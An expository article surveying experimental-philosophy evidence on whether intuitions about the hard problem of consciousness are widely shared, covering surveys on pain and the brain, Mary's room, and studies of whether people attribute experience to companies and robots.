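# Are hard-problem intuitions universal? The evidence from surveys, child development, cultures, languages and history

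## What are hard-problem intuitions, and why ask who has them?

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why and how physical processes give rise to experience. The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the phrase in a 1995 article that grew out of a conference talk in Tucson the year before, as he recounts on his page of *papers on consciousness*. Many philosophers immediately feel that no account of neurons, however complete, could explain why a toothache hurts, and they have tended to assume that almost anyone who thought about it would agree. That assumption can be tested. Researchers have surveyed adults, questioned children, compared societies and languages, and studied old texts. Their findings bear on whether this intuition comes with being human, growing up in a particular culture, or studying philosophy.

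### Experience and the explanatory gap

The hard problem concerns phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, rather than "consciousness" in the sense of being awake. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to feel pain or to look at a bright red square, but normally not to believe that Paris is in France while thinking about something else.

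In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) contrasts the hard problem with the easy problems, such as explaining how people learn, remember, and report what they perceive. The easy problems may take decades to solve, but scientists know what a solution would look like, because each problem concerns a function, and a function can be explained by finding the mechanism that performs it. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, a neuroscientist could in principle trace how the damaged skin sends signals to the brain, how the brain makes the hand pull back, and how the person later remembers the stove and complains about it. Chalmers argues that this would still leave the hard problem of why the processing feels like anything, because finding another mechanism would only explain another function.

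In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine described an "explanatory gap", the apparent failure of any physical account to explain what an experience is like. Philosophers often contrast this with water, because someone who knows enough about H2O molecules can work out why water freezes and boils when it does, and nothing about water seems left unexplained. Knowing which neurons fire during a toothache does not seem to let anyone work out why it hurts. This gap in our explanations does not imply that the ache is something beyond the neurons, so physicalists, who hold that everything about the mind is physical, can accept that the gap exists.

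### The kinds of problem intuition

In 2018 Chalmers turned to the meta-problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. The data for it are the things people say. Sękowski and Rorot (2021), in *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, give an example that one of them heard from a non-philosopher: "Okay, so this is what the brain does, but how do I experience X?" Remarks like this are behaviour, so explaining them is, strictly speaking, one of the easy problems. There should be some mechanism that leads people to make them.

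Chalmers uses the term "problem intuition" for a disposition to make such remarks, or for the judgment behind them. His definition includes conclusions reached by argument, but he is mainly interested in judgments people make before they encounter any philosophical argument. He sorts the central cases into four classes.

Explanatory intuitions are intuitions that consciousness is especially hard to explain. One is that brain science will never fully explain what pain feels like. Another is that a complete account of what a creature does would still leave out what it feels.

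Metaphysical intuitions are about what consciousness is. One example is the thought "My experiences aren't physical things." Another is the idea that consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world, not made of anything simpler. Some people go further and accept substance dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct things and that the mind could exist without the body. A person can have an explanatory intuition without a metaphysical one. For example, they might expect science never to explain pain and still have no doubt that pain is something in the brain.

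Knowledge intuitions are intuitions that experience gives a kind of knowledge that nothing else can give. The standard case is Mary's room, which the philosopher Frank Jackson devised in the 1980s. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she walks out and sees something red. Many readers judge that she learns something new, and would say, "You can't know what red looks like until you've seen it." This class also includes the sense that other minds are closed to us, as when someone says we can never know what it is like to be a bat.

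Modal intuitions are about what is possible, or at least conceivable. The best-known example is "There could be an exact physical copy of me that felt nothing." Philosophers call such a copy a zombie. It would talk, wince and complain of toothache exactly as the original does. A less extreme example is colour inversion. Two people both call tomatoes red and stop at red lights, yet it seems possible that tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other.

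Researchers disagree about which class of intuitions matters most. Chalmers treats the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions as central, while *Zombie Intuitions*, a psycholinguistic study of the zombie case, treats judgments about what is conceivable as the most fundamental. If hardly anyone outside philosophy could make sense of zombies, that would be a serious finding if *Zombie Intuitions* is right and a fairly minor one if Chalmers is.

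Chalmers separates all four classes from distribution intuitions, which are judgments about which systems are conscious, such as "A robot can't feel pain." Someone might say this for a purely physical reason, such as that robots have no nerves, so the judgment alone does not show that the person sees a hard problem. This matters because, as Chalmers noted in 2018, most research on what people think about consciousness was about its distribution. There was also a fair amount of work on intuitive dualism, an unreflective tendency to treat minds as separate from bodies, but most of it was about whether a self could change bodies or survive death. Both kinds of evidence need further argument to bear on the hard problem.

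### How widely shared are they supposed to be?

In 2018 Chalmers wrote that it is easy to get ordinary people to express puzzlement about how brain processes could explain consciousness, and he thought the central intuitions were common well beyond philosophy. But he called their spread an empirical matter, and his working assumption was only that they are widely shared or "have a widely shared basis". He tentatively predicted that knowledge intuitions would be more common than intuitions about conceivability, and explanatory intuitions more common than metaphysical ones. He thought Mary and colour inversion might be the most robust cases.

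Thirty-nine colleagues replied to the article. About a quarter of the commentaries discussed whether the intuitions are universal, widespread or local to certain cultures, according to Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. Chalmers answered these in a separate paper, *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020). He wrote that a good majority of people tend to report problem intuitions, "at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures", a passage quoted by Díaz in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* This claim doesn't cover other societies or earlier centuries, and its meaning also depends on the word "reflective". The claim is easy to test if reflective people are simply those who like to think things over, but if he means people who have already spent time on philosophical questions, he comes close to conceding that the intuitions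 depend on training.

These estimates rest on Chalmers's view that what people say about the mind depends partly on near-universal factors, such as the mechanisms of introspection that most humans share, and partly on variable ones, such as language, culture, theoretical background and individual psychology. The variable factors may sometimes overwhelm the others, but he bets that near-universal factors still play a central part wherever problem intuitions occur.

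The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem* (2019) that the deeper the mechanisms that are supposed to produce hard-problem intuitions, the harder it is to explain why some people lack them. Those people presumably do not perceive or introspect in a radically different way. She therefore suspects shallower causes, such as styles of thinking or entrenched values. By "shallow" she means only that a factor varies across a population; it may still be very hard for any one person to change. So even if some philosophers keep their intuitions for life, whatever arguments they hear, that does not show that everyone has them. This is one reason to find out who has the intuitions before trying to explain them.

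### Concepts, intuitions and beliefs

A person can have a concept without having any problem intuition that involves it. Most people know what pain is, for example, but some of them may see nothing puzzling in the idea that it is brain activity. It is less clear that most people have a general concept of phenomenal consciousness, one that groups pain with seeing red and tasting coffee. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) first subtitled *No Problem*, their cross-cultural study, "Evidence that Problem Intuitions Are Not Widespread", but in another version of the preprint they claim evidence that the *concept* of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. These claims are different, though Díaz points out that it is hard to see how people could have intuitions about phenomenal consciousness without the concept. Chalmers takes no position on whether most people have the general concept, but he thinks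 many or most have concepts of particular experiences, and that these are enough for a thought like "your green could be my red".

Considered beliefs are different again. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers published with David Bourget in 2014, 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. Those figures show what philosophers concluded after weighing the arguments, but not how many of the physicalists feel some pull the other way. In the same survey, 36% held that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which is roughly what one would expect from people who feel that pull but reject it.

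Chalmers says that in such cases other forces outweigh the intuition. This is plausible enough. Joshua Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when a thought experiment produces strong intuitions on both sides, the main reason is that individual people are torn, rather than that different people see the case differently. But if every denial might conceal an outweighed intuition, no survey could ever count against universality. Chalmers himself says it is not obvious that a hidden intuition is always there. Anyone who claims there is one needs separate evidence, and young children are an obvious place to look, since they have had little time to acquire reasons for being physicalists.

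### Three hypotheses

Three broad accounts of where the intuitions come from are in play.

The innate hypothesis is that hard-problem intuitions come from mental mechanisms that nearly all humans develop without being taught, though these need not be at work from birth. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"—it's human psychology that makes it so!*, links the intuitions to psychological biases, which may be what these mechanisms consist of.

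The cultural hypothesis is that people absorb the intuitions from the religion, language and common assumptions around them. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, whose work Chalmers cites, has argued that an English-speaking background distorts what analytic philosophers write about experience.

The training hypothesis is that people acquire the intuitions by studying philosophy. Some teachers' experience suggests this. *Regular people* (2020), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, relays remarks by the philosophers Keith Frankish and Peter Carruthers that their students often see no hard problem until someone persuades them that there is one.

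| If the intuitions are | Children | Other societies | Older texts | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| innate | show signs of them early, before much schooling | show a similar pattern, though its strength may vary | express similar puzzlement in traditions that had no contact | mostly have them, at least as a first reaction |
| cultural | acquire them gradually, in line with the adults around them | differ widely, and some lack them | express them only in certain times and places | have them wherever the surrounding culture supports them |
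| a product of training | lack them | lack them, except among people who have met the arguments | express them only where philosophers had developed the arguments | mostly lack them until someone teaches them |

The evidence will rarely fit neatly into one row. Children hear talk of souls and ghosts from an early age, so an intuition that appears early may not be innate. An adult who has learned some neuroscience may have lost an intuition that came naturally at age five. Old texts were written by small literate groups, often philosophers, so they are a poor guide to what other people thought. Different hypotheses may also be true of different classes of intuition. Perhaps almost anyone would agree that Mary learns something when she sees red, but hardly anyone would think of zombies without a philosopher's help.

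### How a survey measures an intuition

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires like the one in a study by Díaz. Participants read a vignette, a short written case, in which neuroscientists had found that every experience of pain involves activity in one brain region, the dorsal posterior insula. In the vignette, the exact location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. Participants then rated two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). The first, that activity in this region fully explains the properties of pain, tests for an explanatory intuition. The second, that the feeling of pain "is just neural activity" there, tests for a metaphysical one. Low ratings suggest problem intuitions.

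The midpoint of this scale is 3.5, which nobody can choose, so every participant has to lean one way or the other. In a later survey, Díaz used a scale from 1 to 7, which let people without a strong opinion choose 4. An average well above the midpoint means participants on the whole accept the physical account.

Participants in the first survey also rated matching statements about water and H2O, as a comparison. Somebody who dislikes the phrase "is just" may reject it for water as readily as for pain, and that would not be evidence about consciousness. But comparing the pain rating with the midpoint can support a different conclusion from comparing it with the water rating. Suppose the average rating is 4 for pain and 5 for water. Participants then accept that the brain explains pain, but find pain harder to explain than water. From the same numbers, one researcher could report that people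 see no hard problem, and another that people find experience specially difficult to explain.

Even a "disagree" rating needs interpreting. Díaz asked participants to explain their ratings. One wrote that pain is more than neural activity, and another wrote that our understanding of the brain is still very elementary. Both had rejected the physical account, but only the first was expressing a problem intuition.

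## Do ordinary people think the brain can explain experience?

In 2018 Chalmers knew of no experiments on what people say about Mary's room or about whether zombies are conceivable. Researchers have since asked people fairly directly whether science could explain experience, whether pain is just brain activity, and what Mary knows. The answers depend a good deal on the question. About four in five people agree that brain activity explains pain when told that this is a scientific finding, but only about half agree when told that the matter is controversial. About four in five think that Mary, despite her scientific knowledge, does not know what it is like to see red.

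### Which parts of the mind could science explain?

*Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (Gottlieb and Lombrozo, 2018) reports six surveys of about 1,400 people in all. Most were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and the rest were students at Berkeley.

In the first survey, 317 people rated 46 mental phenomena, including falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. For each one, they said how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "science could one day fully explain" it, and whether the idea made them uncomfortable. Each person then rated all the phenomena on one further characteristic, such as complexity. The researchers averaged the ratings for each phenomenon and looked for characteristics that correlated with doubt that science could explain it.

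The best predictor of whether people thought science could explain a phenomenon was their agreement with the statement that it involves a subjective experience and that only the person having the experience can know it. The more they agreed, the less they thought science could explain the phenomenon (a correlation of −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Complexity made almost no difference (−0.06), so people were not simply doubting that science can explain complicated things.

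The next survey, of 218 people, measured three characteristics separately. Some participants rated whether there is something it feels like to have each phenomenon, others whether people know it by introspection, and others whether an outside observer could only guess at it. Each characteristic on its own was associated with doubts that science could explain the phenomenon. When Gottlieb and Lombrozo put all three into one statistical model, whether an outsider could only guess was the strongest predictor, and subjective experience did not detectably improve the prediction. The three sets of ratings were too similar for the model to separate them cleanly, but the result tentatively suggests that people's doubts have more to do with privacy than with experience as such. In Chalmers's terms, that is closer to a knowledge intuition than to an explanatory one.

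The ranking of phenomena doesn't closely follow phenomenal consciousness either. According to an article on the website of the radio station WPSU, participants thought depth perception and the sense of touch were much easier for science to explain than pride or love at first sight. But there is something it is like to touch a hot plate, so if participants had the hard problem in mind, they should have thought touch was hard to explain too.

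Other motives probably contributed. In a further survey of 122 people, the belief that science could explain an ability correlated most strongly, and negatively, with the view that the ability is part of what makes humans exceptional (−0.79). Discomfort with such explanations also correlated almost perfectly with doubt about them, and Gottlieb and Lombrozo could not say whether people dislike explanations they think impossible or reject explanations they dislike. In *Is Some Science Off Limits?*, published by Sinai and Synapses, they suggested that intuitive dualism may explain the results on introspection, and that religious teaching about free will may narrow what people expect of science.

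### One set of ratings, two conclusions

Sytsma and Ozdemir objected to treating these surveys as evidence that people see an explanatory gap. The average rating was above the midpoint of 4 for the vast majority of the phenomena involving experience, so on the whole participants thought science could explain them. In the last two surveys, which covered 92 phenomena each, the average across all phenomena was 4.76 for the online workers and 4.83 for the students.

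An invented example shows why a correlation cannot settle the matter. Suppose two groups rate four phenomena as follows.

| Phenomenon | How private it is (1–7) | Science could explain it: group A | Science could explain it: group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | 2 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Forgetfulness | 3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Pride | 5 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Love at first sight | 6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

Group A's ratings fall steadily as privacy rises, which suggests a gap, but even love at first sight gets 4.8, above the midpoint. Group B's ratings are all 2.5 points lower, so it thinks science can explain none of the four. The correlation between privacy and doubt is still the same in both groups, because subtracting the same number from every rating doesn't change a correlation. A correlation can therefore show which things people think science will explain less well, but not whether they think it will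 fail to explain them.

Sytsma and Ozdemir are right on this point. An average rating of 4.8 does not fit philosophers' assumption that most people think no physical account will explain experience. But people disagreed more than the averages show. In the larger online survey, the standard deviation of people's overall ratings was 1.29. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants leaned towards thinking that science could not explain the phenomena in general. These overall ratings also cover many phenomena that have little to do with experience.

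Someone who isn't a physicalist could also agree with the statement, because they might expect a future science to discover basic laws of consciousness that go beyond today's physics. "Science could explain this" is a weaker claim than "the brain explains this", which is what Díaz tested.

### Pain and water

Díaz ran four surveys, also on Mechanical Turk. In the first, which used the vignettes about pain and water, 81% of the 58 participants agreed that neural activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain is just neural activity.

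Participants rated water much the same as pain. On the six-point scale, the average for "fully explained" was 4.38 for both. For "is just", it was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, a difference that could be due to chance. Philosophers who contrast pain with water would expect the opposite. Still, 4 is the mildest form of agreement on this scale, so many participants accepted the physical account only weakly.

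The text may have influenced the answers, because it described the link between brain and pain as an established finding. People who have just read that the brain determines how a pain feels may agree out of politeness. To test this, Díaz gave 64 new participants different amounts of information. Before rating the statements, one group read the full text, another read only that pain and brain activity occur together, and a third read nothing. The amount of information made no significant difference. Across the groups, 81% agreed that neural activity explains pain and 77% agreed that pain is just neural activity.

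This time, however, participants agreed significantly more with the statements about water than with those about pain. As in group A, most people accepted that the brain explains pain, but less readily than they accepted that H2O explains water. The difference looked larger among people who had read less, as one would expect if the full text was somewhat persuasive. But each group had only about 20 people, too few to establish this trend.

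### Telling people that the question is controversial

For the third survey, Díaz rewrote the text to encourage problem intuitions. The new version described pain as a subjective mental state and neural activity as an objective physical process, and said that people had debated the relationship for centuries. It also said that brain activity *correlates* with the character of a pain, whereas the first version had said *determines*. Among 60 participants, agreement that neural activity fully explains pain fell to 47%, and agreement that pain is just neural activity fell to 57%. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

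It is hard to know which set of answers is closer to what people thought before the survey. The new text may have brought out a puzzlement that the first text suppressed. Or participants may have moved towards the middle because they had just read that experts disagree, as would be sensible on almost any question. Either way, since one paragraph changed the result this much, few participants can have held a firm opinion beforehand.

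Díaz and two other coders then sorted the written explanations of the 26 participants who had denied that pain is just neural activity. Fifteen explanations expressed a problem intuition and fifteen expressed doubts about the state of the science; four expressed both. The coders often disagreed about how to classify an explanation, and Díaz warns against drawing strong conclusions from this sorting.

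Díaz nevertheless points out that fifteen people make up 25% of the sample, not far above the roughly 20% who rejected the physical account in the earlier surveys. The comparison is misleading because the 20% includes people who merely doubted the science, whom the 25% leaves out. If such doubts were as common among the earlier dissenters as among Díaz's, only about one in ten people in those surveys had a problem intuition, and the new text may have more than doubled that share. The 25% may also be too low. At least six participants accepted that pain is just brain activity but denied that the brain explains it, and Díaz did not classify their explanations. They are the participants most likely to have an explanatory intuition without a metaphysical one.

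### Do people doubt consciousness or the science?

The last survey measured the intuitions in more detail. Its 119 participants rated four statements about pain from 1 to 7. Two statements favoured the physical account and two opposed it, and Díaz combined the ratings into a single problem-intuition score. 41% of participants scored above the midpoint, 48% below it and 11% exactly on it. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions "are not widespread". That is fair if "widespread" means that most people have them, but 41% is a large minority.

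He also asked participants about things that might explain their scores. They judged whether the research in the text was good science, and whether science could discover much more about pain. They answered four trick questions that test whether people stop to reflect, such as "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" (The answer is second, not first.) They also rated three statements meant to show how much attention they pay to their inner lives.

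People who thought the science was good or fairly complete had lower problem-intuition scores. Neither reflection nor inward attention significantly predicted the scores. The result for reflection counts against what Chalmers said about reflective people, at least if getting trick questions right is a sign of being reflective in his sense.

Díaz goes much further and concludes that there is probably no hard problem. If there were one, he argues, people's acquaintance with their own experience should produce the intuition. But opinions about the science predict the intuition, and inward attention does not.

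The argument relies heavily on a poor measure of inward attention. Its statements are about feeling close to someone in silence, examining one's feelings to solve personal problems, and the importance of being in touch with emotions. A person could agree with all of these without ever having paid much attention to what a pain is like, so it would be surprising if agreement predicted views about pain and the brain.

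The survey also doesn't show which opinion came first. People already convinced that pain is more than neural activity may rate research poorly if it seems to equate the two. Díaz anticipated this objection and tested whether inward attention accounted for the link between the two ratings. It did not, but he had to use the same three statements. Even the stronger of the two science ratings alone would account for only about an eighth of the variation in people's scores.

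The link with completeness does support one part of his case. People who think science can discover much more about pain are, if anything, optimistic about science. If they also score high on problem intuitions, some high scorers must mean "not yet" rather than "never". In that case, fewer than 41% really had a problem intuition.

Even if Díaz is right about where the intuitions come from, it wouldn't follow that the hard problem is unreal, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. They can also fail to notice a real problem. Hardly anyone wonders why the sky is dark at night, yet this was a serious puzzle for astronomers who thought the universe was infinite and unchanging. Gottlieb (2018) is more careful in *Can we explain the human mind and experience?*, where she says that the surveys she ran with Lombrozo do not reveal the actual limits of science.

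Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, makes a better argument from similar evidence. Philosophers who believe in a gap between the physical and the phenomenal usually defend it by appealing to intuitions. This defence works only if those intuitions are natural and therefore widespread, though there might still be a gap even if they are not. The strength of Ozdemir's argument depends on how common the intuitions are. An intuition that two people in five report is weak support for a theory of mind, but it is too common to dismiss as a quirk of philosophers.

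### What did people agree to?

The average ratings of the four statements in Díaz's last survey raise a further difficulty.

| Statement (shortened) | Average rating, 1–7 |
|---|---|
| The feeling of pain is just neural activity | 4.66 |
| The feeling of pain is a different thing from neural activity | 3.70 |
| Neural activity fully explains the properties of pain | 4.24 |
| Neural activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain | 4.33 |

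Participants' ratings of the first two statements were consistent, since they leaned towards saying that pain is neural activity and against saying that it is something else. But on average they leaned slightly towards both of the last two statements, which look like opposites.

Some of this may come from a general tendency to agree with survey statements. People who agreed more with one of the two statements did tend to agree less with the other, which Díaz takes as a sign that his measure works. But "fully explains" has at least two natural meanings. It can mean that brain activity accounts for which pains a person has and whether they throb or stab, which the text had just described. It can also mean that brain activity accounts for why pain feels like anything at all, which is the hard problem. A participant who had the first meaning in mind could consistently accept both statements.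 Many of the 81% in the first survey may have agreed only that the brain explains which pains people have, and this is the most serious weakness in the case that people see no explanatory gap. Díaz accepts that there may be better ways to ask about the relevant kind of explanation.

The evidence that people see pain as physical is somewhat firmer. In both surveys that presented the question as open, participants were more willing to say that pain is neural activity than that neural activity explains pain. This fits Chalmers's prediction that the intuition that consciousness is hard to explain is more common than the intuition that it is non-physical.

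Pain is also an awkward example. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter describes an experiment in which he and Justin Sytsma asked participants about a soldier who is badly injured in battle but feels nothing until the fighting is over. About 70% said the soldier had a pain during the battle but did not feel it. Most philosophers think an unfelt pain is impossible. If many people think of pain as something in the injured part of the body, they may not take a question about "the properties of pain" to be about experience. Díaz replies that his text referred to felt properties, and that people answered in much the same way when he asked about "the feeling of pain".

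He expects problem intuitions about colour to be rarer still, partly because people are more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. But Chalmers thinks colour provides some of the most robust cases. A survey asking the same questions about seeing red would be an easy way to test this disagreement.

The samples were also small. Díaz's four surveys had 301 participants in total, nearly two-thirds of them men. With 58 people, a result of 81% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so we can safely say that a majority of the population sampled agreed. But a result of 47% from 60 people could easily mean that anywhere from just over a third to three-fifths of that population agreed. These margins account only for chance, not for any differences between Mechanical Turk workers and other people.

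### Consciousness, digestion and the brain

Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, asked people the same questions about consciousness in general and about digestion. Participants judged whether each consists of something physical, whether the physical part is necessary for it, whether that part is sufficient, and whether it interacts with the physical world. People generally gave physicalist answers about digestion but mixed answers about consciousness. The researchers conclude that both physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes to consciousness are common.

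Digestion is a useful comparison because it is also something the body does, whereas water is a substance. The result is less favourable to physicalism than Díaz's first survey and closer to his last. This may be partly because the subject changed from a pain in the foot to consciousness, which covers far more. When Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public to say in their own words what consciousness is, 89% described it as something receptive, such as having or knowing something, and much of what people know does not feel like anything.

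Some participants may also have been thinking of the soul. Metzgar and colleagues found that people with a stronger belief in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers about consciousness. The cultural hypothesis predicts this if people learn about souls from their religion, but people who already feel that the mind is not physical may find a religion that teaches that souls exist easier to believe. It is also unclear which came first for other traits that go with finding consciousness mysterious.

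People can also believe that consciousness happens in the brain and still see it as separate from the brain's other activity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "Cartesian theater" for the idea that everything comes together at one place in the brain and consciousness happens there. He thinks the idea is false but that most people believe it. In *The Cartesian Folk Theater*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2021) tested whether most people do believe it, using a series of studies with 2,057 participants.

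In a drawing task on a computer, people marked the parts of the brain they thought were involved in consciousness. They tended to mark a single confined area towards the front and leave out most of the brain, although they could have marked several areas or a very large one. They did not do this for unconscious thinking. They also marked a smaller area for the experience of a sight or sound than for the brain's analysis of it, and they believed that consciousness partly happens after the analysis is over. What they knew about the brain made no difference to their answers.

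This belief about timing may be one source of the explanatory intuition. Anyone who thinks that experience begins after the brain has finished processing a sound will naturally think that an account of the processing leaves the experience out. But on this view, the missing experience is a further event in the front of the brain, which a neuroscientist could look for. Forstmann and Burgmer deliberately defined the belief so that a physicalist could hold it. Their task also gave people little room to say that consciousness is nowhere in the brain, although in earlier research that they describe, 97% of people who were asked an open-ended question about the mind's location said it was in the head or brain.

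### What does Mary know?

The most one-sided result so far comes from Mary's room. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) presented a version of the story to members of the US public, and 82.1% said that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. The answer was common in every demographic group. Chalmers had predicted this for knowledge intuitions. It also fits Gottlieb and Lombrozo's finding that people most doubt that science can explain something when an outsider could never truly know what is going on.

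The result is weak evidence that people reject physicalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the case depends on a claim that Mary knows everything physical before she leaves the room. That is very hard to imagine, and a participant may instead picture an ordinary scientist who has read many books and would obviously have something left to learn. Even someone who takes the story as written can think that seeing red is a brain state, and that you have to be in that state to know what it is like.

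If the surveys are even roughly right, many people must think that experience teaches something no textbook can, and yet have no objection to its being brain activity. In one survey, 82% said that Mary does not know what red is like, and in Díaz's first survey, 79% said that the feeling of pain is just neural activity. If a single group had answered both questions this way, at least 61% would have accepted both statements, since at most 39% (18% plus 21%) could have rejected at least one. With the more cautious wording of Díaz's third survey, the minimum falls to 39%, which would still be a sizeable group. Nobody has yet reported putting both questions to the same people.

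## Do people have the philosopher's concept of experience, and do they apply it to machines?

Surveys about pain and the brain, or about Mary's room, work only if participants take the questions to be about experience. Philosophers usually assume they do, because many think everyone has the general concept of phenomenal consciousness, even without a name for it. Philip Goff wrote in 2017, "Almost everyone believes that there is something that it's like to be a hamster." Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, collects several such remarks and calls the idea behind them the obviousness claim.

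Hardly anyone outside philosophy uses the term "phenomenal consciousness", so researchers test whether people have the concept by asking them what a company or a robot can feel, and checking whether they sort mental states the way philosophers do. As Reuter explains, researchers assume that anyone who has the concept and thinks something can feel pain will probably think it can have other experiences too.

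### Can a company feel regret?

In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz gave people ten sentences about a fictional company, Acme Corporation, and asked how natural each sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted or intended averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about experiences, such as "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain", averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. In another study, people found it natural to say that Acme regretted a decision (6.1) but odd to say that it was feeling regret (2.8).

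Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they don't apply it to companies because companies have the wrong physical make-up. They argued that a company could easily be in a state with roughly the causes and effects of depression. Suppose a department at Microsoft warns the others whenever cash runs low, and they all stop their projects to reflect on their mistakes. People would still find it odd to say that Microsoft feels depressed.

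Sytsma and Machery gave a simpler explanation in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. A company cannot smile, laugh or wince, so someone who thinks of joy as whatever makes people smile and laugh would find it odd to say that Acme is feeling joy, even if they had no concept of phenomenal consciousness. To show how much behaviour matters, Sytsma and Machery asked 22 students in Pittsburgh to rate sentences about what Acme might do. "Acme Corporation just hired a new head of marketing" averaged 6.6, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. This difference, which has nothing to do with consciousness, was about as large as the one between beliefs and experiences.

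Adam Arico found another flaw, according to Reuter. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" mentions what the regret is about, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" does not. Arico therefore varied the use of "feeling" separately from the mention of what the emotion was about, with sentences such as "McDonald's is feeling upset" and "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling". Using "feeling" made no difference to how natural the sentences sounded, but mentioning the ruling made a large difference.

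Another of Knobe and Prinz's results is harder to interpret. They told participants about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, and asked whether it could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. People evidently don't think that only flesh and blood can have feelings. But the chair also made requests and complained when people carried them out badly, so its behaviour may have persuaded participants.

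Sytsma and Machery concluded that, to show that people have the philosopher's concept of experience, later experiments should compare things that behave and function in the same way. Otherwise, people who say that one has feelings and the other doesn't may just be responding to differences in what each can do.

### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, used a simple robot called Jimmy. In one story, Jimmy had to find a red box among boxes of three colours and put it in front of a door, and did so. In another, the red box gave Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy did not try to move it again. Other participants read the same stories about a human. Depending on the story, they answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), where 4 meant "not sure". Wyrwa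 gives the average ratings:

| | Human sees red | Human feels pain | Robot sees red | Robot feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Non-philosophers | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

Seeing red and feeling pain are philosophers' standard examples of phenomenally conscious states. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that if it were obvious to everyone that both states are phenomenally conscious, ordinary people would treat them alike. On average, philosophers denied that a robot saw red or felt pain, while non-philosophers said that it saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' category. The difference between the two groups appears to be real, since a project that repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies found it again.

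The philosophers' answers don't fit the argument perfectly. Their average of 3.48 for "sees red" is only about half a point below "not sure", and individual philosophers disagreed a good deal. They were much more confident that the robot felt no pain. Their two ratings of the robot differed by 1.46 points, compared with 2.61 for non-philosophers. If treating the two states differently is a sign of lacking the category, philosophers show it too, though more weakly. More likely, some of them took "see" in a sense that does not require experience.

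### Does "see" just mean "detect"?

We might say that a self-driving car saw a cyclist without meaning that the car had an experience. Several critics, including Chalmers and the philosopher Bryce Huebner, have suggested that non-philosophers understood the question about Jimmy this way. If so, we cannot tell from their answers whether they have a concept of experience.

Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this by having participants read about the robot Jimmy or a human called Timmy and tick every statement that seemed right, such as that he "detected green", "saw green" or "located the green box". Only 7 of 25 participants ticked that Jimmy saw green. But Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, noticed that the results for Timmy were strange too. Only 16 of 28 people ticked that he saw green, and only half ticked that he detected it, though he had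 picked out the right box by its colour.

Sytsma suspected that the format caused this result, because some statements were about "green" and others about "the green box". He repeated the experiment with more people, using blue instead of green, and then changed the list step by step. In the first repetition, 42% ticked that Jimmy saw blue. When all the statements were about "the blue box", slightly more than half ticked that he saw it. In the last version, which left out "detected", a statistically significant majority did.

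People are therefore willing to say that a simple robot sees, but we still don't know what they mean by it. When participants were offered both words, they ticked "saw" about as often as "detected", and Sytsma himself suspects that people treat them as synonyms in this context, which is roughly what the critics claimed. Sytsma could answer that his participants showed no sign of having another sense of "see" that involves experience, but the task gave them no reason to use one.

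In their cross-cultural study, Sytsma and Ozdemir tried to remove the ambiguity by repeating the robot experiment with added questions, such as whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". People still tended to say that the robot experienced red, and were reluctant to say that it experienced pain. According to Reuter, the average rating for "experience red" did not differ significantly from the rating for "see red".

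Sytsma and Ozdemir may have replaced one ambiguous verb with another. We can say that a town experiences heavy rain or that a company experiences a fall in sales. Reuter cites a study of everyday conversations in which Sytsma and Eugen Fischer found that people do not use "experience" in the sense that experts intend.

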